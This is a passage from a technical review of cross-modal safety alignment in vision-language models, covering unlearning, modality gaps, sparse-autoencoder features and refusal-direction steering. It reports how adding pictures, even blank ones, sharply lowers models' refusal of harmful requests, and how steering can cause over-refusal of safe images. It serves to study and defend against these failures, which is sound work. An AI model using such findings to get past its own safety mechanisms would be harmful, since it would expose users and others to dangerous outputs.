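Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, tried this on two versions of LLaVA, an early open vision-language model. They used unlearning, which trains a model away from particular outputs. They updated only the decoder, and left the vision encoder and projector unchanged. Their training minimised

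L = −0.5 L_harm + L_refuse + L_keep

L_harm is high when the model gives a harmful answer a low probability, so training with the minus sign makes such answers less likely. L_refuse is low when the model gives a stock refusal to a harmful request. L_keep measures how far the model's responses to ordinary questions have moved from the original model's.

All the training data were text, but the effect carried over to pictures. The share of harmful responses from LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 75.7% to 7.5% on one set of attacks that use pictures, and from 37.5% to 1.8% on another set from the JailBreakV benchmark. Unlearning on image-text data took more than six times as long and left these rates at 28.5% and 21.0%. The researchers attributed this weaker result to the narrow coverage of the image-text data, which consisted only of pictures of text.

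Hu and colleagues argued that success of this kind is weak evidence about how models handle harmful pictures, because the benchmarks put the harm in the question as well. They had a safety classifier judge the examples in four benchmarks, including JailBreakV, with and without the picture. In each benchmark, fewer than 1% of the examples were judged harmful with the picture but not without it. A model trained on text could therefore pass by refusing the question.

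This objection does not clearly apply to the other set of attacks, which pairs harmful pictures with harmless prompts. But there is another reason for caution: when Hu and colleagues applied the same unlearning method to LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model began to repeat itself and scored zero on two tests of general ability. A model that produces repetitive text rarely gives harmful instructions, so it can look safe on any kind of input. Chakraborty and colleagues' model kept its accuracy on questions about ordinary pictures, so the two runs evidently differed. But such questions usually need only a word or two in reply, so they might not reveal repetition.

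Hu and colleagues then compared ordinary safety training on text with training on image-text pairs, using VLSBench, where the question does not give the harm away. These are the shares of safe responses:

| Model | Before training | After training on text | After training on image-text pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.6% | 14.0% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 13.8% | 67.4% | 78.4% |

They stress that text training lags behind. But for Qwen2-VL-7B, training on text still raised the rate of safe responses by more than 50 points on a benchmark designed so that text alone would not be enough. Most of the gain came from warnings, and refusals made up only 11.7% of its responses. If the gain reflects better detection of harm, the model must already have been extracting much of the relevant information from pictures, and text training taught it to act on it.

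It may instead reflect general caution. The benchmark contains only harmful pairs, so a model that adds warnings to everything would score well. Text training also lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's score on MM-Vet, a test of general ability, from 53.8 to 46.5, although training on image-text pairs lowered it further, to 30.3.

Training labelled "text-only" can still include pictures. *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (2025) describes attaching an all-black picture to every text example during training, following Hu and colleagues. The picture carries no information about the request, but the model still learns to refuse with a picture present. Because blank pictures alone can change refusal, this might account for some of the transfer. In the same paper, text training updated only the decoder, while image-text training also updated the projector, so the two methods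 differed in more than their data.

More recent work on transfer mostly concerns facts. *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (2025) taught models facts through either text or images and then made the models unlearn them. Unlearning through the same kind of input as the original learning reduced accuracy by similar amounts on text and images, while unlearning through the other kind had an uneven effect. If refusal works the same way, which nobody has shown, refusal learned from text should be easiest to change for both text and images by training on text.

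*Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) tested four unlearning methods on several vision-language models and found that unlearning from image-text examples carried over to text-only questions much better than unlearning from text carried over to image-text questions. This could mean that answering questions about a picture uses all the mechanisms that answering text questions uses, plus others. But image-text examples also contain text, so they directly train the model on the kind of input used in the text-only test.

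Architecture may matter too. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) points out that Chakraborty and colleagues tested transfer in only one direction and on only one family of models. It tests both directions in three architectures that combine text and images differently, and tries to close the remaining gap by choosing which blocks of the model to train.

Even if training on text clearly carried over to pictures, this would show only roughly where the model uses the same mechanism for both. Training changes many weights at once, and some may be in the last layers, where the model turns a decision into words. Two separate ways of recognising harm could both feed into those layers, and strengthening those layers with text would then also raise refusal of pictures. Training might also create a connection that the original model lacked. Ablation avoids this second problem because it tests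 the model without retraining it.

A failure to transfer is even harder to interpret. LLaVA-1.5-7B gained only seven points on VLSBench from text training. Its refusal of pictures may depend on weights that text training did not change. Or it may use the same weights for both but fail to detect the harm in the picture, so the strengthened refusal mechanism is never triggered.

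## Representations common to text and images

Training a model to refuse harmful text may not change how it handles harmful pictures, because the decoder may represent pictures in a form that the refusal mechanism cannot use. A mechanism learned from text can respond to a photograph of a bicycle theft only if the photograph's activations partly resemble those that words about bicycle theft produce. Researchers have studied this resemblance mostly with harmless content such as clocks, colours and capital cities.

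### The modality gap

The modality gap is the separation in activation space between image inputs and text inputs with the same meaning. Researchers first described it in models like CLIP, which have no decoder. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and its developers trained the two together so that a photograph and its caption would get similar vectors. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports in its review of earlier work that image and text vectors still occupy separate regions of the space.

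Decoders also have a gap between image and text representations. In *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024) plotted activations from a middle layer of Idefics2, an open vision-language model. The activations at image and text positions grouped mainly by type of input rather than by task.

One way to measure the gap is to average the activations over many images, average them over many texts, and take the distance between the two averages. Another is to check whether an image is more similar to its own caption than to someone else's. The two can seem to disagree. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and that these were the activations for four inputs:

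| Input | Activation |
|---|---|
| Photograph of a bicycle | (10, 2) |
| Photograph of a cat | (10, −2) |
| The word "bicycle" | (0, 2) |
| The word "cat" | (0, −2) |

The two photographs have a cosine similarity of 0.92, while the photograph of the bicycle and the word "bicycle" have a similarity of only 0.20, so the gap between images and text is large. The photograph still matches "bicycle" better than "cat", with which its similarity is −0.20. This is because the first number in each vector encodes the kind of input, while the second encodes the content in the same way for images and text. Subtracting the average photograph, (10, 0), from each photograph would make the match exact, which is the idea behind D'Incà and colleagues' correction with randomly coloured images. Real activations are much less tidy, but a large gap and common content can coexist in them for the same reason.

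### The semantic hub hypothesis

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* that the middle layers of a language model place inputs with similar meanings near one another, whatever form the inputs take. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that one region of the brain integrates information from separate visual, auditory and other areas. Under this hypothesis, a model's early layers map a sentence, a line of code or an image into a common space, the middle layers compute there, and the last layers convert the result into the form of the output. They also proposed that the model's main training language organises this space. In a model trained mostly on English, a Chinese sentence or a patch of red would lie near the corresponding English words.

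For an image, its own caption and an unrelated caption, the hypothesis predicts that in the middle layers

sim(image, own caption) > sim(image, unrelated caption)

where sim is the cosine similarity between activations. Wu and colleagues tested this on 1,000 captioned photographs with LLaVA-7B and Chameleon-7B, an early-fusion model. In both, matching pairs were more similar than mismatched ones. LLaVA's image encoder comes from CLIP, whose training matched pictures with captions, so some of the similarity in LLaVA may come from the encoder. That explanation doesn't work for Chameleon, which makes its result more informative.

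The researchers also used the logit lens, which converts an intermediate layer's activation into scores for words, using the step normally applied to the last layer's activation. They showed LLaVA plain red, green, blue and black images. In some middle layers, the highest-scoring word in the whole vocabulary was the correct colour for more than 20% of the patches, which is low for plain colours but far above chance.

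To test whether the model uses the common space, they showed Chameleon an image with two colours. At the patches of one colour, they replaced the activations from a chosen layer onwards with the output vector for a third colour's name minus the output vector for the original colour's name. They then asked which two colours the image contained. An answer counted as a success only if it named both the new colour and the unaltered one, because a general push towards saying the new colour would have affected both. At the best layer, the intervention succeeded for more than 80% of the 48 colour combinations.

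Chameleon's decoder can treat a word vector at an image position as a colour. This doesn't show that the decoder represents an ordinary red patch as a word vector, since the replacement might work more like inserting a word into the image. The researchers could not test harder questions, such as where one colour lay relative to the other, because Chameleon got those wrong even without the intervention. The experiment covered only four plain colours in one model, so it provides limited evidence about photographs of crimes.

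### Task representations

A decoder has to represent the task it should perform as well as the content of its input. Given "Gray Wolf : Canis lupus" and four similar pairs, a language model will answer the next animal with its Latin name without being told the rule. Earlier work on text found that the activation at the marker between the last query and its answer encodes the rule. This activation is called the task vector.

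Luo and colleagues took task vectors from text examples and used activation patching to copy each one into a run where the model received only a picture. They tested six tasks, such as giving a country's capital, an animal's Latin name or a food's colour, with 100 queries per task. An answer counted as correct if its first token matched the expected token.

With the picture alone, the three models they tested scored 0 to 1%. With the task vector from text, LLaVA-1.5 scored 32%, the early-fusion model Mantis-Fuyu 31% and Idefics2 51%. Repeating a common answer from the examples would have scored 14%. Idefics2 did worse with five picture examples in the prompt, scoring 43%, than with the vector from text. The researchers suggest that picture examples give a noisier task vector, because the model has to recognise each picture before it can infer the rule.

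The task vector can even come from a language model that has never processed an image. Luo and colleagues gave the same text examples to the language models that LLaVA-1.5 and Idefics2 were built from, then copied the resulting task vectors into the vision-language models. Accuracy on images was 37% for LLaVA-1.5 and 52% for Idefics2, slightly better than with the vision-language models' own vectors. The cosine similarity between the two versions of a task vector was 0.95 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.89 for Idefics2, compared with an average of 0.58 for mismatched vectors.

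This result shows that an operation learned from text can be applied to visual input, which gives some hope that refusal learned from text will also carry over to images. But the task vector transfers only the operation. To answer with a Latin name, the model still has to recognise the wolf from the image positions, where the activations remain distinct from those for text. Refusal similarly requires both a response, which the model may have learned from text, and recognition that the image shows something harmful.

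### Splitting activations into features

A single similarity score compares everything two activations encode. For a photograph of a red bicycle on a beach, it can't show whether the bicycle, the colour or the beach is represented the same way as in text. Examining individual neurons doesn't help much, because many respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is that a model has more concepts to represent than its activations have numbers, so it represents each concept as a direction spread over many numbers.

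A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover these directions. It converts an activation x into a much longer list of numbers, f, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from that list:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of f is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of D is the direction that the feature adds to the rebuilt activation x̂. Training adjusts W, D, b and c to minimise

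‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features or using them strongly. The constant λ sets the balance between them. Some versions drop the second term and keep only a fixed number of the strongest features. After training, the activation for the photograph might be broken down into 3 times a "bicycle" direction plus 2 times a "red" direction plus 1 times a "beach" direction. A researcher labels the features afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate each one most.

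To find out whether a feature is common to text and images, researchers can compute its modality score. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, give it as

score = mean activation on images / (mean activation on images + mean activation on text)

A feature that averages 1.2 on images and 0.4 on text scores 0.75. Features that score near 1 are image-only, those near 0 are text-only, and those in the middle respond to both.

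However, the score doesn't measure whether a feature has the same meaning in text and images. A feature that responds to bicycles in photographs and to commas in text could score 0.5. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) had people describe what activated each feature in images and, separately, in text, and counted the feature as common only if the descriptions matched. Lee and colleagues instead checked whether an image feature and a text feature were active on the same image-caption pairs. These methods can classify the same feature differently, which accounts for some of the disagreement between studies.

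### Conflicting results

The result most favourable to features common to text and images comes from Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer of LLaVA 1.5 and compared the most active 1% of features when the model answered a text question such as "What is a clock?" with the most active 1% when it described a picture of a clock, using a prompt that did not contain the word. For nearly all the classes they examined, many of the same features were active in both cases.

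Olson and colleagues took the features for the picture from the activations for LLaVA's written response, not from the visual tokens. They were therefore comparing two pieces of text about clocks, so the overlap is unsurprising. It shows that LLaVA uses its ordinary features when it writes about a picture, but not whether the picture's own activations contain those features. They describe the result as qualitative and preliminary.

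Rajaram and colleagues trained autoencoders on five layers of LLaVA-NeXT's decoder, using both image and text tokens from a collection of 1.2 million captioned images. Each autoencoder had about 32,000 features, with an average of five active at a time. They concluded that the representations of images and text were "quite disjoint", though raters found more shared features in later layers.

They also tested this by steering. They subtracted the average activations for pictures of one class from those for another and added the difference at the image positions, which could make LLaVA-NeXT describe a photograph of a chicken as a pizza. A steering vector built from the names of the two classes worked no better than a random vector.

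This seems to contradict the colour experiment, in which word vectors did change what Chameleon reported. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Chameleon learned images and text together from the start, while LLaVA-NeXT is a late-fusion model. Wu and colleagues replaced the activations from one layer onwards, while Rajaram and colleagues added a vector at a single layer. A plain colour is also much simpler to represent than the difference between a chicken and a pizza. Neither result can be generalised to all vision-language models.

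Studies of CLIP-type models also find a split. Costa and colleagues trained standard autoencoders on CLIP's vectors for equal numbers of photographs and captions, and most features scored close to 0 or 1. They then tried an autoencoder based on matching pursuit, which picks the feature whose direction best matches the activation, subtracts that feature's contribution, and repeats the process on what is left. Many more of this autoencoder's features had intermediate scores.

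Costa and colleagues suggest that the early steps remove what is specific to images or to text, leaving what the two share. For the photograph (10, 2) above, the first step would remove (10, 0), leaving (0, 2), which is the vector for the word "bicycle". A standard autoencoder could do as well in this example because the two directions are perpendicular. Matching pursuit should help most when the directions overlap, since a standard autoencoder compares every feature with the full activation, and a strong signal for "photograph" can interfere with all of them.

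Lee and colleagues tested whether a concept has the same direction in images and in text. They trained separate autoencoders on the image vectors and text vectors of four CLIP-type models, then matched features that were active on the same image-caption pairs. The image and text features for baseball had a correlation of 0.67, but the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between their directions was 0.42, an angle of about 55 degrees. More strongly correlated pairs had smaller distances, but even at correlations of 0.8 or more, the distances did not cluster near zero.

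### Comparing a model with its language backbone

Autoencoders can also show what changed when developers trained a language model to accept images. Model diffing compares the features of two related versions of a model. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026) applied it to three vision-language models and the language models inside them.

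In one study, researchers took an autoencoder that others had trained on the language model and continued training it on activations from the vision-language model as it processed 50,000 pairs of a picture and a question. Because training started from the existing features, each feature could be compared directly with its earlier version. Features with a high cosine similarity between their old and new directions had survived more or less unchanged, while training on images had probably repurposed those with a low similarity.

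Batra and colleagues counted a feature as adapted if it was active on visual questions and its direction was among the 25% that had turned the most. By this rule, about 5% of features were adapted in LLaVA-MORE, 20% in PaliGemma 2 and 13% in InternVL3.5-2B. The rule can count at most 25% of features as adapted, however much vision training changed the language model, so these figures don't measure the share of the model that training altered.

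Ablation provides more useful evidence. In PaliGemma 2, the researchers selected adapted features that were especially active on questions about spatial relations and removed their directions at the text positions, one feature at a time. Accuracy on the relevant spatial questions fell by 12.3 points on average, while accuracy on general visual questions fell by 0.1. When they selected features only for being active on spatial questions, whether or not they were adapted, general accuracy fell by 25.9 points. This suggests that the model needs many of the features that were not adapted to answer questions of any kind. Removing the same spatial features from PaliGemma 2 before instruction tuning had only about a third of the effect on average.

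They used the same method to look for features linked to unsafe answers on VLSBench, the benchmark in which the harm comes from combining a picture and a question. Across 1,061 candidates in PaliGemma 2, removing a feature lowered the rate of unsafe answers by 9.7 points on average, and the best feature in each of six categories lowered it by 18 to 28 points. They excluded some candidates because removing them made the model's output collapse, which also prevents unsafe answers. Since every test input combined a picture with text, it is unclear whether the same features affect answers to harmful text alone.

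### How much of the split comes from the autoencoder

Costa and colleagues got different proportions of common features when they applied different autoencoders to the same vectors, which shows that the autoencoder is responsible for some of the split.

Lee and colleagues explain how this can happen. Suppose a concept's direction in images has a cosine similarity of ρ with its direction in text. An autoencoder with enough features will reconstruct both best by giving each direction its own feature, so the concept appears as one image-only feature and one text-only feature. If the autoencoder is forced to use a single feature, it uses a direction halfway between the two and loses a fraction (1 − ρ)/2 of the concept's squared strength in each kind of input. For baseball, ρ is 0.58, so the loss would be 21%.

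A standard autoencoder therefore represents partly similar text and image directions as entirely separate features. The two baseball directions have a cosine similarity of 0.58, which is high because unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions usually have a similarity near 0. Modality scores of 0 and 1 would hide that similarity. When Lee and colleagues trained separate autoencoders on CLIP's image and text vectors and then matched up their features, they retrieved the right caption for an image 16.0% of the time, compared with 6.1% for a single autoencoder trained on both. Much of the common content was in CLIP's vectors, but the single autoencoder had not put it in the same features.

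The 0.42 distance may also partly reflect the autoencoders rather than the model. Two autoencoders trained separately on the same text might learn somewhat different directions for baseball. The distance between those directions would be a useful baseline, because only the excess over it could be due to the difference between images and text.

Some of the split also comes from the model itself. Luo and colleagues' plots showed a separation inside the decoder, as did Rajaram and colleagues' failed attempts to steer with class names, and neither result depended on an autoencoder. Batra and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after comparing ways to train their autoencoders. Training on image tokens moved the features away from those of the language model, especially in early layers, which they attribute to the form in which the projector delivers visual tokens. They therefore trained only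 on text tokens, reasoning that text positions pick up visual information through attention while keeping the language model's features.

That choice gives a better comparison with the language model, but it leaves out the positions where a split is most likely. Olson and colleagues' use of LLaVA's written response has the same effect. The studies that find the most in common between images and text have mostly looked at text positions, or at the final positions where the answer forms. Studies of the image positions find much less in common, at least in early layers. No study here estimates what percentage of the split is due to the model. CLIP's vectors are a poor guide to that percentage because they come from two separate encoders, whereas a decoder processes both kinds of input with the same layers.

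### Common content without common use

Even a feature common to text and images may affect the answer in only one of the two cases. When Luo and colleagues put text examples in the prompt and followed them with a picture, LLaVA-1.5 and Idefics2 each scored 18% and Mantis-Fuyu 9%, close to the 14% for repeating a common answer. Reading the examples would have created the task vector in each model, but the models often failed to use it on a picture on their own. The same vector worked much better when the researchers copied it to the right position.

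Rajaram and colleagues found most of the features common to text and images in later layers, but zeroing all the image positions after layer 12 barely affected how coherent LLaVA-NeXT's descriptions were. They infer that the model has moved the image information out of those positions by then. Coherence is a weak test, since a model can write a fluent description of the wrong object. But if they are right, many of the common features at the image positions appear too late to affect the output.

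Attention heads can also treat the same content differently depending on whether it comes from text or an image. Which positions a head reads from depends partly on the activations at those positions, including whatever marks them as image or text. In the two-number example, a head that reads only from positions whose first number is near 0 would pick up the word "bicycle" and ignore the photograph, even though both have the same second number. This may be one reason why Nikankin and colleagues found so little overlap between the components that handle text and image versions of a task.

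## The refusal direction across text and images

An attention head can fail to use a photograph's content because of the photograph's form, and the refusal mechanism could fail on pictures for the same reason. Researchers can test this with the refusal direction, which is the difference between the model's average activations on harmful prompts it refuses and on harmless prompts it accepts. They can compute this direction from text alone and then test its effect on pictures.

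### Three measurements

Researchers can test whether text and images share a refusal direction in three ways. They can compute a second direction from harmful and harmless pictures and take its cosine similarity with the text direction. They can project a picture's activation onto the text direction to get its refusal score. They can also steer along the text direction while the model processes a picture and see whether it refuses more often, which is the only one of the three tests that can show that the direction affects behaviour.

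A good result on one measurement doesn't guarantee a good result on the others. Take an imaginary model whose activations have two numbers, and which refuses whenever the first is above 2. The average activations are as follows:

| Input | Average activation | Raw score | Score after subtracting (3, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless text | (0, 0) | 0 | |
| Harmful text | (4, 0) | 4 | |
| Harmless pictures | (3, 5) | 3 | 0 |
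| Harmful pictures | (4.6, 5) | 4.6 | 1.6 |

The text direction is (4, 0). The image direction is (4.6, 5) − (3, 5) = (1.6, 0), which points the same way, so the cosine similarity is 1. But the model refuses both harmful and harmless pictures, because any picture adds 3 to the first number. Suppose that blank coloured pictures also average (3, 5). Subtracting their average leaves harmless pictures with a score of 0 and harmful ones with 1.6. The model now refuses neither, because the signal from harmful pictures is only 40% as long as the signal from harmful text and falls short of the threshold.

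Steering also depends on the subtraction. Doubling the raw scores gives 6 for harmless pictures and 9.2 for harmful ones, so the model still refuses everything. Subtracting first and then doubling gives 0 and 3.2, so the model refuses only the harmful pictures.

The averages also don't show how scores vary between pictures. A mean of 1.6 could come from every harmful picture scoring 1.6, or from four in ten scoring 4 and the rest scoring 0. In the first case, the model registers all the harm weakly. In the second, it registers some of the harm at full strength and misses the rest, and amplifying the signal would not help with the pictures it missed. Distinguishing the two cases requires the scores of individual pictures.

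### The angle and length of the refusal vector

Wang and colleagues computed a separate refusal vector for each kind of input to Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. They used AdvBench-Omni, their dataset of the same instructions presented as text, images of text, speech, video and mixtures of these. For each kind of input, they subtracted the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones, then compared each resulting vector with the one for plain text.

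| Input | Cosine similarity with the text vector | Length relative to the text vector |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | 0.974 | 1.007 |
| Image of the words | 0.941 | 0.948 |
| Video of the words | 0.896 | 0.853 |
| Text combined with one other kind of input | 0.73 to 0.86 | 0.45 to 0.72 |

When an instruction was contained in one kind of input, the vectors were nearly the same as for text. When it was split between text and another kind of input, they rotated by roughly 30 to 43 degrees and lost between a quarter and a half of their length. The loss of length weakened the signal more than the rotation did. A rotation to a cosine of 0.73 removes 27% of the signal along the text direction, while shrinking to 0.45 of the original length removes 55%. In the researchers' decomposition, length accounted for 88.3% of the variation in the signal and direction for 9.8%.

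They also followed the signal through the layers, scoring each input x by

p(x) = ⟨h(x) − μ, v⟩ / ‖v‖²

where h(x) is the activation, μ the average over harmless text, and v the text refusal vector. On this scale, harmless text averages 0 and harmful text averages 1. Harmful instructions in a single kind of input stayed above 0.9 after layer 16. Split instructions climbed to about 0.95 at layer 12, dropped sharply, and recovered only to about 0.7.

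For any kind of input, the average score of the harmful instructions is the sum of two parts:

average p = offset + (relative length × cosine)

The offset is the score that harmless instructions of that kind already have. In the constructed example, harmful pictures score 0.75 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.15, of which 0.75 is the offset. For the split instructions, the part of the score beyond the offset can be at most 0.72 × 0.86, or 0.62, which is below the 0.7 they reached. If the figures come from comparable layers, some of the 0.7 is offset, and the score overstates how well the model separates harmful split instructions from harmless ones.

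### The objection from drawn text

The images used to obtain the 0.941 cosine all show black text on a white background. The model can read this text, and it then processes much the same content as in the typed version. Speech and the videos of words have the same problem. We would therefore expect high cosines even from a model that can't detect harm in photographs.

A high cosine also isn't specific to refusal. The harmful and harmless instructions differ in topic and phrasing as well as in harm, and all of these differences remain when the model reads the words from a picture. A vector for cookery instructions minus sport instructions would probably also have a high cosine between its typed and drawn versions. Wang and colleagues' figures would be easier to interpret alongside a baseline like this and the cosine between two text vectors computed from separate halves of the data.

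There is some direct evidence that scenes behave differently. The researchers found that activations for generated pictures of the same instructions were much less similar to those for text than activations for drawn words were. They compared whole activations, so the result doesn't give the angle between refusal vectors. They do not report the cosine between the text vector and one computed from harmful and harmless scenes, which would settle whether the two directions match.

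The objection is weaker against the split-instruction result. Those instructions also used drawn words, so legibility was not an obstacle, yet the vector still lost up to half its length.

Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*, ran a similar comparison on three models that accept text, images and audio, but they computed the directions differently. They subtracted the average activation on harmful requests that the model answered from the average on harmful requests that it refused. Both groups are harmful, so the direction has less to do with topic. The directions for different kinds of input were highly similar, most of all at the last layer. But the decoder uses the last layer's activation to choose its first word, and refusals tend to start with the same few words whatever prompted them, so the similarity there may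 reflect a common way of starting a refusal. The high similarity over roughly the last third of the layers is better evidence, though not free of the same problem. Some of the images probably also contain written requests, since a sample response in the grading instructions transcribes a line of text from an image.

### Where pictures fall on the text direction

D'Incà and colleagues avoided drawn words in their main test, which asked models to caption safe and unsafe pictures from a collection called ViSU. They computed the refusal direction d̂, scaled to length one, from 100 harmful and 100 harmless text instructions. To measure how well it separates the pictures, they defined a score for each layer:

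Sep = mean of cos(h, d̂) over unsafe pictures − mean of cos(h, d̂) over safe pictures

A useful direction would give a clearly positive score. Before any correction, the score was close to zero in Gemma 3 and only slightly higher in Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. Safe and unsafe images both projected strongly onto the refusal direction, as in the constructed example.

Their correction subtracts the average activation for N randomly coloured images:

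μ₀ = (1/N) Σ h(coloured image)

h_c = h − μ₀

After this recentring, safe pictures moved towards the accepted text prompts and unsafe ones towards the refused prompts, and Sep rose across layers in all three models. Coloured images suit this step because they carry no information about harm that the subtraction could remove by accident. Eight of them worked almost as well as 128.

The rise in Sep is weaker evidence than it looks, and steering is a better test. A cosine ignores length, so a weak signal can score as high as a strong one once nothing else is left in the activation. In the example, the average harmful picture has a cosine of 1 with the text direction after the subtraction, but the model still doesn't refuse it. Subtracting a large common component also shortens every activation, and this alone makes the same difference along d̂ produce a larger difference in cosine.

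### Steering pictures with a direction from text

D'Incà and colleagues first doubled each activation's component along the text direction, one layer at a time. In the great majority of layers, the models refused unsafe pictures more often than safe ones. This shows that a direction computed without pictures has a causal effect on whether the models refuse them. The safe pictures control for the possibility that steering just makes the models refuse more of everything.

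Steering at some layers also made the models refuse safe pictures. In the most extreme case, steering at layer 10 of Gemma 3 led the model to refuse 96.4% of them. Even at the layers where steering worked best on unsafe pictures, it could make a model refuse many safe ones, and stronger steering made this worse in Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. In Gemma 3, doubling the strength was enough to reduce refusal of unsafe pictures.

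The researchers then built the recentring into a method they call modality-agnostic refusal steering. It works at one layer, in three steps. The method projects the recentred activation onto the refusal direction and discards the result if it is negative:

s = max(0, ⟨h_c, d̂⟩) d̂

It sets the size of the push from the distance between the recentred activation and the nearer of two text averages, one for accepted and one for refused prompts:

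r = min(‖h_c − μ(accepted)‖, ‖h_c − μ(refused)‖)

Finally, it adds a push of that size to the original activation:

h̄ = h + r · s / (‖s‖ + ε)

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. A picture on the safe side of the coloured images gets no push. Because the formula divides s by its own length, a picture just over the line gets a push whose size is set by r, however far over it was. The method therefore uses the projection only to decide which side a picture is on, so it can work when the signal from pictures is weak. In the example, harmless pictures stay at 0. Harmful ones are 1.6 from the accepted average and 2.4 from the refused one, so they move by 1.6, to 3.2, and cross the threshold.

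The next table shows the share of safe and unsafe ViSU images that each model refused without steering, with the method but without its recentring step, and with the full method.

| Model | No steering: safe / unsafe | Without recentring: safe / unsafe | Full method: safe / unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1% / 18.2% | 4.0% / 26.4% | 1.3% / 43.3% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.1% / 0.2% | 99.2% / 97.1% | 7.3% / 68.1% |
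| InternVL3.5 8B | 0.5% / 11.2% | 63.9% / 72.8% | 10.3% / 70.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.1% / 14.2% | 14.8% / 97.9% | 2.2% / 78.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.1% / 22.9% | 5.3% / 66.4% | 0.6% / 51.1% |

The effect of recentring was clearest in Molmo2, which refused practically every picture without it. With recentring, its refusal rate was 61 points higher for unsafe pictures than for safe ones. Recentring also widened this gap in Gemma 3 and InternVL3.5. In the two Qwen models, the uncorrected direction already separated unsafe from safe pictures well, and recentring narrowed the gap by 7 to 11 points because it removed more refusals of unsafe pictures than of safe ones. The offset therefore varies a lot between models, and in some it is small enough to ignore.

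Without steering, Molmo2 refused 0.2% of unsafe pictures. Steering it along a refusal direction taken from text, with the strength also set from text, made it refuse two-thirds of them. The information that separates unsafe pictures from safe ones was present along the text direction, but the model wasn't using it to refuse. Steering also raised LLaVA-1.5-13B's refusal rate on unsafe pictures by 28 percentage points, even though the model had refused only 33% of the harmful text prompts, so its direction was based on only 33 refusals.

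The models were only asked to write captions, so a low refusal rate before steering doesn't prove a safety failure. The test does show whether the text direction distinguishes between the pictures. Steering lowered Qwen3.5's accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a hard test of reasoning about images, from 35.6% to 24.5%. The other four models kept their accuracy.

The method also raised the refusal rate for harmful videos paired with harmless questions, from 28.8% to 88.2% in Qwen3-VL but only from 4.7% to 11.9% in InternVL3.5. Steering on still images had worked about as well in InternVL3.5 as in Molmo2, so steering that works on one visual format may not work as well on another.

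Wang and colleagues also steered the model, adding a small multiple of the text refusal vector at layers 15 to 17 of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. On instructions split between text and an image, a multiple of 0.02 raised the refusal rate for harmful ones from 78.9% to 91.9%, and the model still answered 88.8% of harmless ones. At 0.1, it refused 99.8% of the harmful instructions but answered only 32.4% of the harmless ones.

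They compared the text vector with one meant to capture what the refusal vectors for all kinds of input have in common. This is the unit vector u that maximises Σ⟨u, vᵢ⟩², where vᵢ is the refusal vector for the i-th kind of input. At the small setting, it did no better than the text vector on these instructions. At the large setting, it preserved more harmless answers (43.4%), but still far too few. Nearly all the useful part of the direction had come from text alone.

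### The representation-shift account

The idea that a picture shifts a model's activations out of the region where text safety training works goes back at least to *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2024). They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on 1,110 harmful questions, each paired with a harmless picture that wasn't needed to answer it. The model gave unsafe responses to 61.5% of the questions with the picture and 1.9% without it. With a blank image instead, the rate was still 56.9%, so the picture's content accounted for little of the increase.

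Their model of this treats the activation h(x, picture) for a question x as an ideal activation h* plus a shift:

h(x, picture) = h*(x, picture) + α[h(x, blank) − h(x)]

The bracket is the difference a meaningless picture makes to the same question, and α, between 0 and 1, is how badly the shift affects the model. Rearranging gives the correction:

h*(x, picture) = h(x, picture) + α[h(x) − h(x, blank)]

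Applying it separately to each question cut the unsafe rate from 61.5% to 3.2%. Accuracy on a set of science questions fell only from 68.0% to 66.1%.

This subtraction is similar to D'Incà and colleagues' recentring, but it tests something different. If the user's picture is blank and α is 1, the formula returns h(x), and the model proceeds as though there were no picture. That is enough when all the harm is in the text. The result shows that a picture can disable refusal of harmful text and that undoing the shift restores it. Because none of the pictures contained harmful content, the experiment doesn't establish whether the restored mechanism would respond to harm in a photograph.

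ShiftDC, which Zou and colleagues proposed in 2025, refines the idea. As Guo and colleagues describe it, ShiftDC compares a multimodal input with a text version of the same input, finds the shift between them, and removes only the part of the shift along the text refusal direction. In the constructed example, the shift is (3, 5) and ShiftDC would remove (3, 0).

### An audit of the directions

Any large enough disturbance might change how often a model refuses, so these corrections need a control. Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026) included one in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*. At three layers in each of five models, they measured the average shift in activations caused by adding a harmless picture to a harmful request. They then subtracted this shift while the model processed the request with an adversarial picture, and compared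 the effect with that of subtracting a random vector of the same length.

At layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model refused all 63 test requests when they were given as text alone, but only 15.9% of them when the picture was added. Subtracting the shift raised the refusal rate with the picture to 61.9%, while subtracting a random vector left it at 15.9%. The shift reliably worked better than the random vector in 13 of the 15 combinations in the grid. This is good evidence that the effect of adding a picture lies along a specific direction.

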